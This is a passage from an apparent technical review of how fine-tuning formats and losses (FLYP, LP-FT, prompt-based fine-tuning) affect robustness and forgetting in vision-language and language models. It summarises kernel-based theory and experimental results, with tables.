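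Across seven such shifts, FLYP beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 4.2 points. The average gain was 5.4 points on the five that were variants of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The gain was 0.6 points on wildlife photographs and 2.1 on satellite images. FLYP also gained 1.8 points on images from the original source.

LP-FT, a simpler remedy, trains the new classifier alone before training the whole image encoder. It did about as well as FLYP under distribution shift, but FLYP did better when Goyal and colleagues averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with its original weights.

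They then looked for the cause by changing one part of FLYP at a time:

- Keeping the captions and training both encoders, but with cross-entropy in place of the contrastive loss, cost 2 points on the wildlife photographs and 0.6 under shift. On ImageNet it also did much worse.
- Freezing the text encoder cost 2.5 and 1.3 points on the wildlife task.
- Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet.
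- Correcting an apparent flaw in the loss made the results worse.

When a batch contains several images of the same class, the loss pushes an image away from captions that describe it correctly. This flaw occurs constantly in a medical task with only two classes, yet removing the loss terms that cause it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the gains come from matching the pretraining process exactly. Their ablations show that neither the captions nor the text encoder is enough to explain the gains. They don't show whether the contrastive loss helps because CLIP was pretrained with it or because it is a better loss for such tasks in general. Distinguishing these explanations would require trying the contrastive loss on a similar model pretrained with a different loss.

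FLYP's tests under distribution shift measure how well the model does its new task in unfamiliar conditions, but not whether it can still recognise things outside that task. Han, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Anchor-based Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language Models* by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and then measuring its zero-shot accuracy on ten other datasets, including flowers, cars and textures. Average accuracy fell from 66.6% to 48.6% with FLYP and to 35.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. LP-FT kept more than FLYP, at 51.0%, without using the pretraining loss.

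Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) reran FLYP in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* and got almost the same result. Their figures are in the table, where DiVE is their own method and ARF is Han, Lin and colleagues' method.

| Model | ImageNet | Five ImageNet variants | Ten other datasets, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
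| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.9% | 35.7% |
| LP-FT | 81.7% | 60.3% | 51.0% |
| FLYP | 82.2% | 59.5% | 49.5% |
| ARF | 82.7% | 61.3% | 55.6% |
| DiVE | 82.5% | 63.2% | 63.7% |

FLYP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning in the last column nearly disappeared when Suzuki and colleagues used other training data. After fine-tuning on the wildlife photographs, zero-shot accuracy on the ten datasets was 51.0% with FLYP and 50.2% with the ordinary method. After fine-tuning on the satellite images, it was 45.1% with FLYP, 44.6% with the ordinary method and 57.9% with LP-FT. However, FLYP improved performance on the wildlife task by about 4 points. Using the pretraining loss can therefore make a model noticeably better at its new task while doing almost nothing to preserve its other abilities.

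Han, Lin and colleagues blame FLYP's captions. FLYP imitates the form of CLIP's pretraining, but CLIP learned from varied descriptions of images, whereas "a photo of a dog" gives only the class. They argue that training on such captions draws all pictures of dogs towards a single point and discards what distinguishes them. ARF therefore adds richer text. Machine-written captions for the training images raised FLYP's zero-shot average from 48.6% to 54.3%, and adding image-caption pairs from a collection similar to CLIP's pretraining data raised it to 55.6%.

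DiVE keeps FLYP's loss and adds a direct constraint on what may change. It takes a reference set of captioned images and measures how far fine-tuning has moved each one's vector:

$$u(x)=f_{\text{after}}(x)-f_{\text{before}}(x)$$

It does the same for the captions and penalises differences between these movements. The vectors may all shift together, but their relative positions stay nearly the same. This kept zero-shot accuracy within 2.3 points of the original model, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. It depends on suitable reference data. The zero-shot average was 63.7% with 3 million images but 55.2% with 8,000.

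## Why might a matching prompt disturb the model less?

A prompt that matches pretraining may disturb a model less because the model starts with a smaller error and can correct it with features it already has. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) formalized this idea as a theorem in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*.

The theorem depends on splitting the training signal into two factors. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the score that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to an answer on input $x$, and let $\ell$ be the loss. By the chain rule,

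$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\chi\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta),\qquad \chi=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}$$

The output derivative, $\chi$, is the model's error. With cross-entropy loss, it equals the predicted probability minus the correct one. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ measures how sensitive the score is to each weight.

Training shows kernel behaviour if it has two properties. One is linearization, which means that the gradient accurately predicts how the score changes at each step $t$:

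$$f(x;\theta_t)-f(x;\theta_{t-1})\approx\nabla f(x;\theta_{t-1})\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$$

The other is fixed features, which means that the gradients stay close to what they were before fine-tuning:

$$\nabla f(x;\theta_t)\approx\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$$

An input's gradient works as a description of that input, with one number per weight. If these descriptions stay fixed, fine-tuning only changes how the model combines features that came from pretraining. The kernel is a measure of how similar two inputs' gradients are:

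$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if, under its prompt, $\chi$ falls to zero on every example as the pretrained model's width (the length of its internal vectors) goes to infinity. This means an infinitely wide model would solve the task perfectly before any fine-tuning. They prove that prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task shows kernel behaviour, given some technical conditions on the network.

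A model with two weights shows why the size of the error matters. Let the score be $ab$, with $a=b=1$, and suppose training should raise it. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves each weight by 0.1 times the error. If the error is 0.5, both weights rise to 1.05 and the score rises to 1.1025. A linear approximation gives 1.1, and the extra 0.0025 comes from the two weights changing together. If the error is 0.12, which is about 4 times smaller, the extra is 0.000144, which is about 17 times smaller.

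A randomly initialized head can't meet the condition for a natural task. Even if the pretrained layers represent a review perfectly, no training has yet connected that representation to the head's "positive" and "negative" outputs, so the error at the start of fine-tuning doesn't shrink as the model gets wider.

### How large is the initial error?

For the review "Delicious food!", the model in the earlier example gave the correct label word a probability of 0.88, so the error signal was about 0.12. An uninformed head gives each class a probability of 0.5, so its error signal is 0.5. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, so the first step would be about a quarter as large with the prompt, as long as $\nabla f$ is equally large in both cases.

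Prashant and colleagues' limit on forgetting falls by less, because it depends on the square root of the loss. The loss is 0.13 with the prompt and 0.69 with the uninformed head, so the prompt lowers the limit by a factor of 2.3. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) derive a limit, directly proportional to the initial error, on how far a model's internal features move during fine-tuning. They describe this limit as loose, but in their experiments features did move further when the initial error was larger.

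Real prompts often start with an error larger than 0.12. Malladi and colleagues measured the average output derivative on nine two-class tasks before any fine-tuning. On two sets of film reviews, it was 0.32 for both in the smaller RoBERTa model, and 0.32 and 0.25 in the larger one. On RTE, the small implication task, it was 0.48 in the smaller model and 0.47 in the larger, hardly better than an uninformed head. On one paraphrase task it was 0.56 and 0.52, worse than an uninformed head. Prompts therefore reduce the starting error substantially for sentiment, but hardly at all for several tasks that compare two sentences.

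These figures also only weakly support the assumption that such tasks are natural, which requires the error to fall as models get wider. The error was lower in the larger model than in the smaller one on four tasks, higher on three and the same on two. This is a rough test because the larger model is deeper as well as wider.

### How an untrained head distorts features

An untrained head can cause further harm because it learns at the same time as the layers below it. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* for a simplified model that predicts $v^\top Bx$, where $B$ turns the input into features and $v$ is the head.

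Suppose the correct answer is $x_1+x_2$, and the pretrained model's only feature is exactly that sum. The ideal head is then $v=1$. Suppose also that $x_2=0$ in all the training examples. If the developer trains only the head, $v$ reaches 1 and the model is right on every input.

If the developer instead trains everything in very small steps, starting from $v=0$, the head and the feature's weight on $x_1$ grow together until they reach about 0.79 and 1.27, respectively. Their product is 1, so the model gets the training examples right. But no training example involved $x_2$, so its weight is still 1. The head has adapted to the larger weight on $x_1$ and is too small for $x_2$, so the model predicts $0.79\,x_2$ where it should predict $x_2$.

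Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. In their setting, stopping early doesn't help, because the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a fixed limit throughout training. Starting with the right head helps. In the example, a head that starts at 1 makes no errors on the training data, so training leaves the model unchanged.

Experiments on image models tested the theory under ten distribution shifts. Compared with training only the head, full fine-tuning raised accuracy on familiar kinds of images from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 66% to 59%. LP-FT, which trains the head first, reached 86% and 69%. On one dataset of animal photographs, it moved the features nearly 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning.

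Prompt-based fine-tuning resembles LP-FT because the label words' vectors act as a head that already fits the model's features. Training a new head first therefore provides part of the prompt's advantage without a prompt. This fits the CLIP experiments, where LP-FT preserved other abilities slightly better than FLYP. Kumar and colleagues' accuracy tests, like FLYP's tests under distribution shift, are only indirect evidence about whether other abilities are preserved.

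*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) applies the kernel theory to LP-FT and attributes the small feature changes both to accurate initial predictions and to the larger weights that the head acquires when trained alone. Those larger weights can also make the model's confidence less reliable. Keeping feature change to a minimum isn't always best for the new task, either. Ren and colleagues found that their image models often did better on it when head training stopped early, which left a larger error for the rest of the network to learn from.

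### Does a smaller error mean smaller steps?

A smaller error leads to smaller steps with SGD, but not necessarily with Adam, the optimizer that developers more often use for language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. Early in training, with a low learning rate $\eta$, this leaves little more than the sign:

$$\theta_t\approx\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\theta\ell)$$

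With a learning rate of 0.00001, each weight moves by about 0.00001 per step whether the error is 0.12 or 0.5. So if the prompt makes every error four times smaller, the steps stay the same size. The size of an example's error still affects how much that example counts relative to others in the same batch.

Malladi and colleagues' theorem covers this sign-based version of Adam only by assuming that the learning rate is lower in fine-tuning than in pretraining, in proportion to the largest initial error. They point out that the best learning rates for fine-tuning do tend to be lower in practice. But the smaller steps then come from the developer's choice of learning rate, so using a prompt instead of a new head doesn't make the steps smaller if the rate is the same.

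That choice can greatly affect forgetting. Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH, a schedule that makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the current loss. They derived it for SGD but ran it with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The table shows their results from teaching Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, facts about invented authors.

| Training | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on four general benchmarks |
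|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

FINCH changes only the learning rate, not the training examples or the loss function. Lowering the rate when the loss is high can therefore protect a model's existing abilities even if the task's format stays the same.

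A prompt could still help under Adam if it let the developer stop sooner. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports when performance on an earlier task dropped at different learning rates. With AdamW, the drop came after 200 steps at a rate of 0.000005, 600 steps at 0.000001 and 1,000 steps at 0.0000005. Multiplying rate by steps gives 0.001, 0.0006 and 0.0005, which are fairly close given that the rates differ tenfold. With SGD, the product was 0.3 at both rates the paper gives figures for. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far the weights have moved in total, so fewer steps should mean less forgetting. But a prompt won't help in this way if the developer trains for a fixed number of steps.

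The direction of the steps might also matter. An untrained head passes the error back through random weights that change quickly at first. According to Ren and colleagues, this can push the features in inconsistent directions, and Adam does not prevent this. The choice of optimizer may also affect forgetting directly, since *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning forgets less when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining.

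### Experiments on 14 tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested whether real fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour, using the smaller RoBERTa model (125 million parameters) on 14 classification tasks. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a kernel classifier, which uses the pretrained model's gradients as features and never changes the model. If the kernel classifier does as well as fine-tuning, the features needed for the task were already in the pretrained model.

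With a prompt, the kernel classifier consistently came close to fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. Similar performance alone doesn't show that fine-tuning works like the kernel classifier, so the experiments also tested for linearization and fixed features, and eight tasks consistently passed.

Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, and some were lenient. A task passed the linearization test if the linear approximation achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement. It passed the test for fixed features if the kernel's entries changed, on average, by less than twice their original size.

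The table shows the effect of replacing the prompt with a classifier head when fine-tuning with SGD on 64 examples per class. The figures are accuracy, except for the duplicate-question task, where they are F1.

| Task | Prompt, fine-tuned | Prompt, kernel | Head, fine-tuned | Head, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
| Customer reviews | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 82.6 |
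| Duplicate questions | 69.2 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 48.4 |
| RTE | 68.9 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 50.0 |
| SNLI | 77.3 | 65.5 | 61.9 | 50.1 |
| News topics | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Question types | 93.2 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 81.9 |

With a prompt, the kernel classifier nearly matched fine-tuning on the reviews and the duplicate questions, but it fell well behind without one. The prompt made no difference on news topics, and the kernel classifier did better without it on question types. The prompt for question types was only a blank and a colon in front of the question, which Malladi and colleagues think gives the model too little information.

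They have similar explanations for other failures. In SNLI, for example, putting the label word "Maybe" between two sentences produces ungrammatical text. They tried alternative prompts on several tasks but not on these two, so the explanations remain untested.

Malladi and colleagues first trained each head in this comparison with the rest of the model frozen, as in LP-FT, so the results don't measure the harm from an untrained head. They suggest that a prompt helps in some way that a head already fitted to the training data does not.

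A test with null prompts shows that a model can reach similar accuracy by learning in different ways. With 16 examples per class, removing the words "It was" from the film-review prompt lowered the accuracy of fine-tuning only from 89.0% to 88.1%, but lowered the accuracy of the kernel classifier from 88.3% to 78.3%. The model still learned the task without the words, but its original features were less adequate, so it probably had to change more.

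Some results don't fit the theory well. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa was nearly at chance on RTE, yet the kernel classifier could learn the task. On SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa started well above chance, but the kernel classifier did poorly. Starting well above chance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for kernel behaviour.

### What the theory implies for other abilities

The kernel also gives an estimate of how training on one input affects the model's output on another. If SGD shows kernel behaviour, a step on training input $x_t$ changes the score on any other input $x$ by

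$$f(x;\theta_t)-f(x;\theta_{t-1})\approx-\eta\,\chi_t\,K(x,x_t)$$

The model's outputs therefore change most on inputs whose gradients resemble those of the training examples. Malladi and colleagues used this formula to study how a model learns a task, but they did not measure forgetting, so applying it to the model's other abilities is an inference.

Let $g(x)$ be the score of an answer the model could already give, such as "Paris" in "The capital of France is ___." The same reasoning gives

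$$\Delta g(x)\approx-\eta\,\chi_t\,\nabla g(x)\cdot\nabla f(x_t)$$

A matching prompt makes the error $\chi_t$ smaller, but it may also increase the overlap between the two gradients, because the new task now uses the same kind of blank and the same output layer as the old ability. If the error is four times smaller but the overlap is more than four times larger, the prompt damages the old ability more than the head does. Abilities that share the prompt's format can therefore change a lot even when the model changes little overall.

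The output layer shows how this could happen. Since the score of "great" is $w_{\text{great}}\cdot h$, its gradient with respect to $w_{\text{great}}$ is $h$, the vector at the blank. When two texts could both take "great" in the blank, this layer adds $h(x)\cdot h(x_t)$ to the overlap between their gradients. This term is large if the blanks appear in similar contexts. A new classifier head adds nothing, because the model's old word predictions don't use it. Training on reviews might therefore change how the model completes "The weather was ___" more than how it names capitals.

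Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, derive a formula for forgetting itself. For a model that trains on new task B until it converges, with squared error as the loss, the change in its predictions on old task A is

$$\Delta f_A=-K_{AB}\,(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,r_B$$

Here $r_B$ is the initial error on the new task, $K_{AB}$ is the overlap between old and new inputs, and $K_{BB}$ is the overlap among the new ones. $\lambda$ sets the strength of an optional penalty for changing the weights. With one old input, one new example and no penalty, the expression reduces to $-(K_{AB}/K_{BB})\,r_B$. If the overlap between the two inputs is a tenth of the new example's overlap with itself, correcting an error of 1 moves the old prediction by 0.1.

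The formula suggests that how much training disturbs the model depends on both the initial error and the overlap. It doesn't include the number of steps, so under these assumptions, a prompt that only speeds up training to the same end point doesn't disturb the model any less.

The overlap principle is exact only when the developer freezes the model and trains a linear output layer, and it is an approximation for full fine-tuning. In Hidekel and Raviv's experiments on small image classifiers, one to six directions in the space of the model's outputs accounted for 50–90% of the change. Forgetting can therefore be concentrated in a few directions, where a broad average would hide it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the principle to models that generate text token by token.

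It is less certain whether kernels describe large language models well. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable in sufficiently wide pretrained transformers. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that in real language models the kernel changes during fine-tuning, although its directions remain fairly stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) induces kernel behaviour by penalising movement away from the original weights.

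Even an accurate linear model can fail to predict forgetting. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using SGD and LoRA. For each fact, they tracked the margin, the gap in log probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. Their linear model predicted how small weight changes would affect these margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But all five of their preregistered predictions about forgetting failed.

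In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change to the weights about 18 times larger than the largest change on which the linear model had been tested. With Adam, the effects of a small change stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps. Malladi and colleagues trained for about 1,000 steps on a two-class task with 16 examples per class.

Su and Zhang had more success with a cautious upper limit on the probability that a fact would be forgotten. The limit held in all 112 test conditions, but it applies only to facts whose margin is large compared with how much the linear model's coefficients shift during a trial run.

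## Do models fine-tuned with matching prompts keep what they knew?

Models fine-tuned with matching prompts still lose some of what they knew. The only close comparison in language models shows a small advantage over fine-tuning with a classifier head. A full test would train two copies of the same model on the same data, one in a matching format and one in a non-matching format, until both reach the same accuracy on the new task. It would then measure an ability the training did not target. Few experiments come close to this, and most lack either a second format to compare against or a measure of retention.

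### Resisting a shortcut

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues tested an ability that RoBERTa already has before fine-tuning. "The managers near the scientist resigned" doesn't imply "The scientist resigned", but it contains every word of that sentence. Models trained on MNLI tend to judge that the second sentence follows from the first because of the shared words.

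HANS tests for this shortcut with a set of pairs. The conclusion follows in half of them, so a model that always accepts it scores 50%. PAWS and the Scramble Test work in a similar way. PAWS pairs questions such as "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" with versions that swap the names. The Scramble Test pairs sentences such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" with their reverse.

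Utama and colleagues fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa model on 16 to 512 examples per label. For MNLI and SNLI, the template put a blank between the two sentences, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as label words. They drew five random training sets of each size and reported the median result. The table gives the scores after training on 512 examples per label, with each test of the shortcut to the right of its training task. The scores for duplicate questions and PAWS are F1, and the others are accuracy.

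| Training | MNLI | HANS | Duplicate questions | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Classifier head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |
| Prompt, with a penalty for moving the weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Prompt, with the first 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

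Prompt-based fine-tuning made the model much better at each task but worse at resisting the shortcut. The average score on HANS doesn't show how lopsided the change was. In one part of HANS, where the second sentence rearranges words from the first, the model's accuracy reached 100% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and fell below 10% on pairs where it doesn't.

The prompt-trained model beat the one with a classifier head by 2.2 points on HANS, 2.8 on PAWS and 0.3 on the Scramble Test. These gaps are small compared with the losses of 7.8, 22.2 and 14.6 points from the untrained model, and with the differences between prompts. Utama and colleagues tried three more MNLI templates, all from Gao and colleagues' automatic search. Their HANS scores after training were 52.7, 53.2 and 56.0, the lowest of which is almost the same as the score of the model with a classifier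 head.

The comparison has other limits. A new head gives random answers before training, so we can measure how well the model with a head performs afterward, but not how much it has lost. The prompt-trained model also did better on the new tasks, by 2.9 points on MNLI. The table could therefore understate the prompt's advantage, if learning more of MNLI means learning more of the shortcut, or overstate it, if a better model does better on every test. HANS is also close to the training task, so it tests whether the model still judges sentence pairs carefully, but is little evidence of whether it has kept unrelated knowledge, such as geography.

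The training data also encourages the shortcut, because when an MNLI pair shares many words, the conclusion rarely fails to follow. This probably explains why the amount of data mattered more than the amount of training. When Utama and colleagues trained for longer on the same number of examples, performance on the pairs that contradict the shortcut dropped in the first few passes and then levelled off. With the same number of training steps, a model that saw 32 examples per label many times did better on HANS than one that saw 512 per label once. A prompt that lets the developer stop training sooner would therefore have helped little here.

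Penalizing movement away from the original weights protected more than the choice of format did. The penalty enters the loss as

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is the value of weight $i$ before fine-tuning. The factor $\alpha$ grows during training, so the penalty is strongest at the start and fades. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects the weights most important to earlier tasks, but this simpler version treats all weights alike and needs no pretraining data. It recovered about 70% of the loss on HANS and about a third of the losses on PAWS and the Scramble Test. The cost was 1.6 points on MNLI and less on the other two tasks.

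Freezing most of the model was less reliable. It nearly restored the HANS score but lowered the MNLI score by almost 8 points, and the Scramble score fell further than it did with no protection.

Smaller models fared worse. After prompt-based fine-tuning, the smaller RoBERTa fell from 58.1 to 49.9 on HANS and the larger BERT from 55.4 to 50.0, so they no longer did better than a model that always accepts the conclusion.

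### Frequency shock

Kazemi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on some facts affects a model's recall of others. They used an 11-billion-parameter T5 model and wrote every query in span-corruption format. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly completed "Marat Makhmutov was born in ___" with "Moscow". After fine-tuning on other people's birthplaces, it answered "Baku", even though Moscow and Baku had each been the answer to five training queries.

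Kazemi and colleagues call this frequency shock. The model learned from its pretraining text that Moscow is a much more common answer than Baku. Fine-tuning on examples in which the two are equally common makes it give Baku a higher probability than before. Suppose the person's name alone makes Baku twice as likely as Moscow, and Moscow is otherwise the more common birthplace by 13 to 4 (the number of times each city appears as an answer in one of the datasets). Together, these give odds of 13 to 8 in favour of Moscow. If the model learns from fine-tuning that both cities are equally common, only the name affects the odds, which become 2 to 1 in favour of Baku.

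To see the effect on a larger scale, they counted how often the model named ten common cities, such as London and Paris, and ten rarer places, such as Tirana and Oldham. After training on data in which every answer to a type of question was equally frequent, the model named the common cities almost a third less often and the rarer places six times as often. Its accuracy when it named a rarer place fell from 47.9% to 14.4%.

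Range shift is the extreme case, in which the model mostly gives answers it saw during fine-tuning. Kazemi and colleagues tested for it with queries whose answers were all different from those used in fine-tuning, so any answer the model repeated from fine-tuning was wrong.

The table shows how often the model's top answer was right in three tests, averaged over 41 types of fact. In one test, answers had similar frequencies in the training and test sets. In another, each training answer appeared equally often. In the third, no answer appeared in both sets. For the few-shot results, the model was given ten solved examples in its input and was not fine-tuned.

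| Model and method | Similar frequencies | Equally frequent training answers | No shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **11 billion parameters** | | | |
| Zero-shot | 35.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot | 47.0% | 42.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 51.9% | 43.6% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned, with pretraining task mixed in | 52.7% | 45.6% | 19.5% |
| Fine-tuned, averaged with few-shot | 53.5% | 46.9% | 26.2% |
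| Both remedies | 53.4% | 47.2% | 26.7% |
| **60 million parameters** | | | |
| Zero-shot | 18.4% | 18.4% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 28.5% | 25.9% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuned, with pretraining task mixed in | 31.6% | 26.2% | 10.5% |

Fine-tuning helped a great deal when the test answers resembled the training answers. When the two sets had no answers in common, it slightly harmed the large model, while the small model lost over half its correct answers. The large model often still ranked the correct answer near the top. The share of queries with the right answer among its five best guesses rose slightly, from 31.7% to 32.4%, while the small model's share fell from 16.4% to 9.7%.

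These averages understate how many individual facts changed. For birthplaces, Kazemi and colleagues compared the large model's answers one by one. When each answer appeared equally often in the training set, the model got 115 right before fine-tuning and 122 after, but only 57 were right both times, so it lost about half of the birthplaces it originally got right. When the training and test sets shared no answers, it kept 3 of the 63 it originally got right. For the other 60 it named a wrong place, and 59 of those places came from the training set.

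Some of the gains came from learning what kind of answer to give. When frequencies were similar, the model corrected 115 birthplaces for which it had named the wrong place. In 90 of those cases it had named the right country, and fine-tuning taught it to give the city.

Both remedies restore the model's expectations from before fine-tuning. One adds 15 span-corruption examples to each batch for every factual query, so that names appear about as often as they did in pretraining. In the test with no shared answers, this returned the large model exactly to its zero-shot score and undid about two thirds of the small model's loss, but it makes training much longer. The other remedy averages the fine-tuned model's scores for each answer with those of the original model given solved examples. This worked better in the large model but requires running two models for each query. Across the three tests,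 the two remedies together averaged 42.5%, compared with 37.8% for fine-tuning alone and 38.9% for solved examples alone.

The queries matched T5's pretraining as closely as a factual question can, so a matching format is not enough to prevent this damage. But the experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned on another format, such as plain questions with no sentinels, so the results can't show whether the matching format reduced the damage, increased it or made no difference.

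### Natural and unnatural templates

In *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021) trained BERT to fill in facts, using either natural sentences such as "Albert Einstein was born in ___" or bare labels such as "Albert Einstein place of birth ___". Before this training, BERT answered 31.1% of the queries correctly with natural sentences and 6.4% with bare labels. Training on a single example of each type of fact made no difference, but with enough examples the two formats reached the same accuracy.

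A template closer to ordinary text therefore gave the model a much better start but no lasting advantage. The test used the same types of fact as the training. Both templates also kept the blank and the word-prediction layer, so the test compared formats that resemble pretraining to different degrees and included none that don't resemble it at all.

Training on only ten examples of each type of fact lowered accuracy on the natural queries from 31.1% to 24.0%. With 30 examples, accuracy rose above 31.1%, and with 1,000 it reached 48.4%. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that ten examples are enough to change the weights but too few to represent the facts well.

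They also measured something closer to retention by leaving out one type of fact at a time, training on the other 40 and testing the one left out. Accuracy rose for 24 types and fell for 17. Some of the changes were large:

| Type of fact left out of training | Before | After training on the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| Language of a work | 64.2% | 33.0% |
| Country of origin | 28.7% | 11.2% |
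| Capital | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Part of | 23.6% | 36.7% |
| Subclass of | 30.7% | 48.2% |

Training on other facts in the same fill-in-the-blank format can therefore help or hurt a great deal. A query about a continent looks much like a query about a country, so the model may have learned to answer both with countries, which would be a form of range shift. Including a type of query in training didn't always help either. Accuracy on queries that name a capital and ask for its country fell from 73.8% to 64.0% when training left them out and to 51.5% when it included them. These results fit the concern from the kernel theory that a shared format increases the overlap between old and new tasks, but Fichtel and colleagues did not test a classifier head or the unnatural templates, so the format may not be the cause.

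### Comparisons at equal accuracy on the new task

The best-controlled comparison uses image models. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on ten tasks, including satellite images, traffic signs and house numbers. They compared FLYP, which keeps CLIP's pretraining loss, with fine-tuning through a classifier head and several other methods. To measure forgetting, they froze the fine-tuned image encoder and trained a new linear classifier on its vectors for a different task. They then compared that classifier's accuracy with the accuracy of one trained on the original encoder's vectors. The averages over the ten tasks are below.

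| Method | Accuracy on the new task | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP (pretraining loss) | 92.2% | −5.1 points |
| FLYP with cross-entropy instead | 91.7% | −3.9 points |
| Classifier head | 91.9% | −4.4 points |
| LP-FT (head trained first) | 91.6% | −2.6 points |
| LP-FT with a penalty for moving the features | 91.7% | +0.9 points |

Models learned the new tasks about equally well with all five methods, but FLYP, which keeps the pretraining loss, caused the most forgetting on average. It caused more forgetting than the classifier head on seven of the ten tasks, and more than its cross-entropy version, which differs only in the loss, on nine. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained five models on ImageNet with both FLYP and the cross-entropy version, and FLYP caused more forgetting in all five (four versions of CLIP and a different image-text model called FLAVA).

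The classifier head in this experiment started from CLIP's vectors for the class names rather than from random weights, as did the standard method in Goyal and colleagues' experiments. It therefore began with the same predictions as FLYP, so any difference between the two comes from the training and not from a better start. Starting the head with random weights might have caused more forgetting.

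These results seem to conflict with the zero-shot tests, in which FLYP kept more accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning after training on ImageNet, but the two kinds of test measure different things. Zero-shot classification requires the image and text encoders to be aligned, and ordinary fine-tuning changes only the image encoder. CLIP can then fail to match a picture of a flower to the right name, even if its image vectors still distinguish one flower from another. FLYP trains both encoders together, so it may keep them aligned while losing more image detail. A developer who needs zero-shot classification could reasonably prefer FLYP, while one who plans to train new classifiers on the same encoder could prefer LP-FT.

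Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compare language models at equal scores in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, but they measure robustness, not retention. They adapted more than 350 models to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on 15 other question sets drawn from sources such as news articles, film plots and medical papers. Some models had a new head that marks where the answer starts and ends. Others generated the answer with their existing layers. For T5 and BART, a similar model, this included a version in which the answer fills a gap.

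Models that score higher on SQuAD tend to score higher on other datasets too, so Awadalla and colleagues measured how far each model was above the trend for its SQuAD score. If fully fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD usually score 50 on the other datasets, a model that scores 80 and 55 is 5 points above the trend. Among models trained on a few examples, those trained with a prompt were above the trend and those trained with a new head were not. Awadalla and colleagues attribute this to the prompt-trained models keeping some of their zero-shot robustness.

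In GPT-style models, the advantage shrank as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. The two models with the largest advantage were also bigger than every other model trained on a few examples, so their size may have contributed. Training only a small share of the weights, with LoRA or similar methods, made no noticeable difference to robustness in either format.

### Learning several tasks in turn

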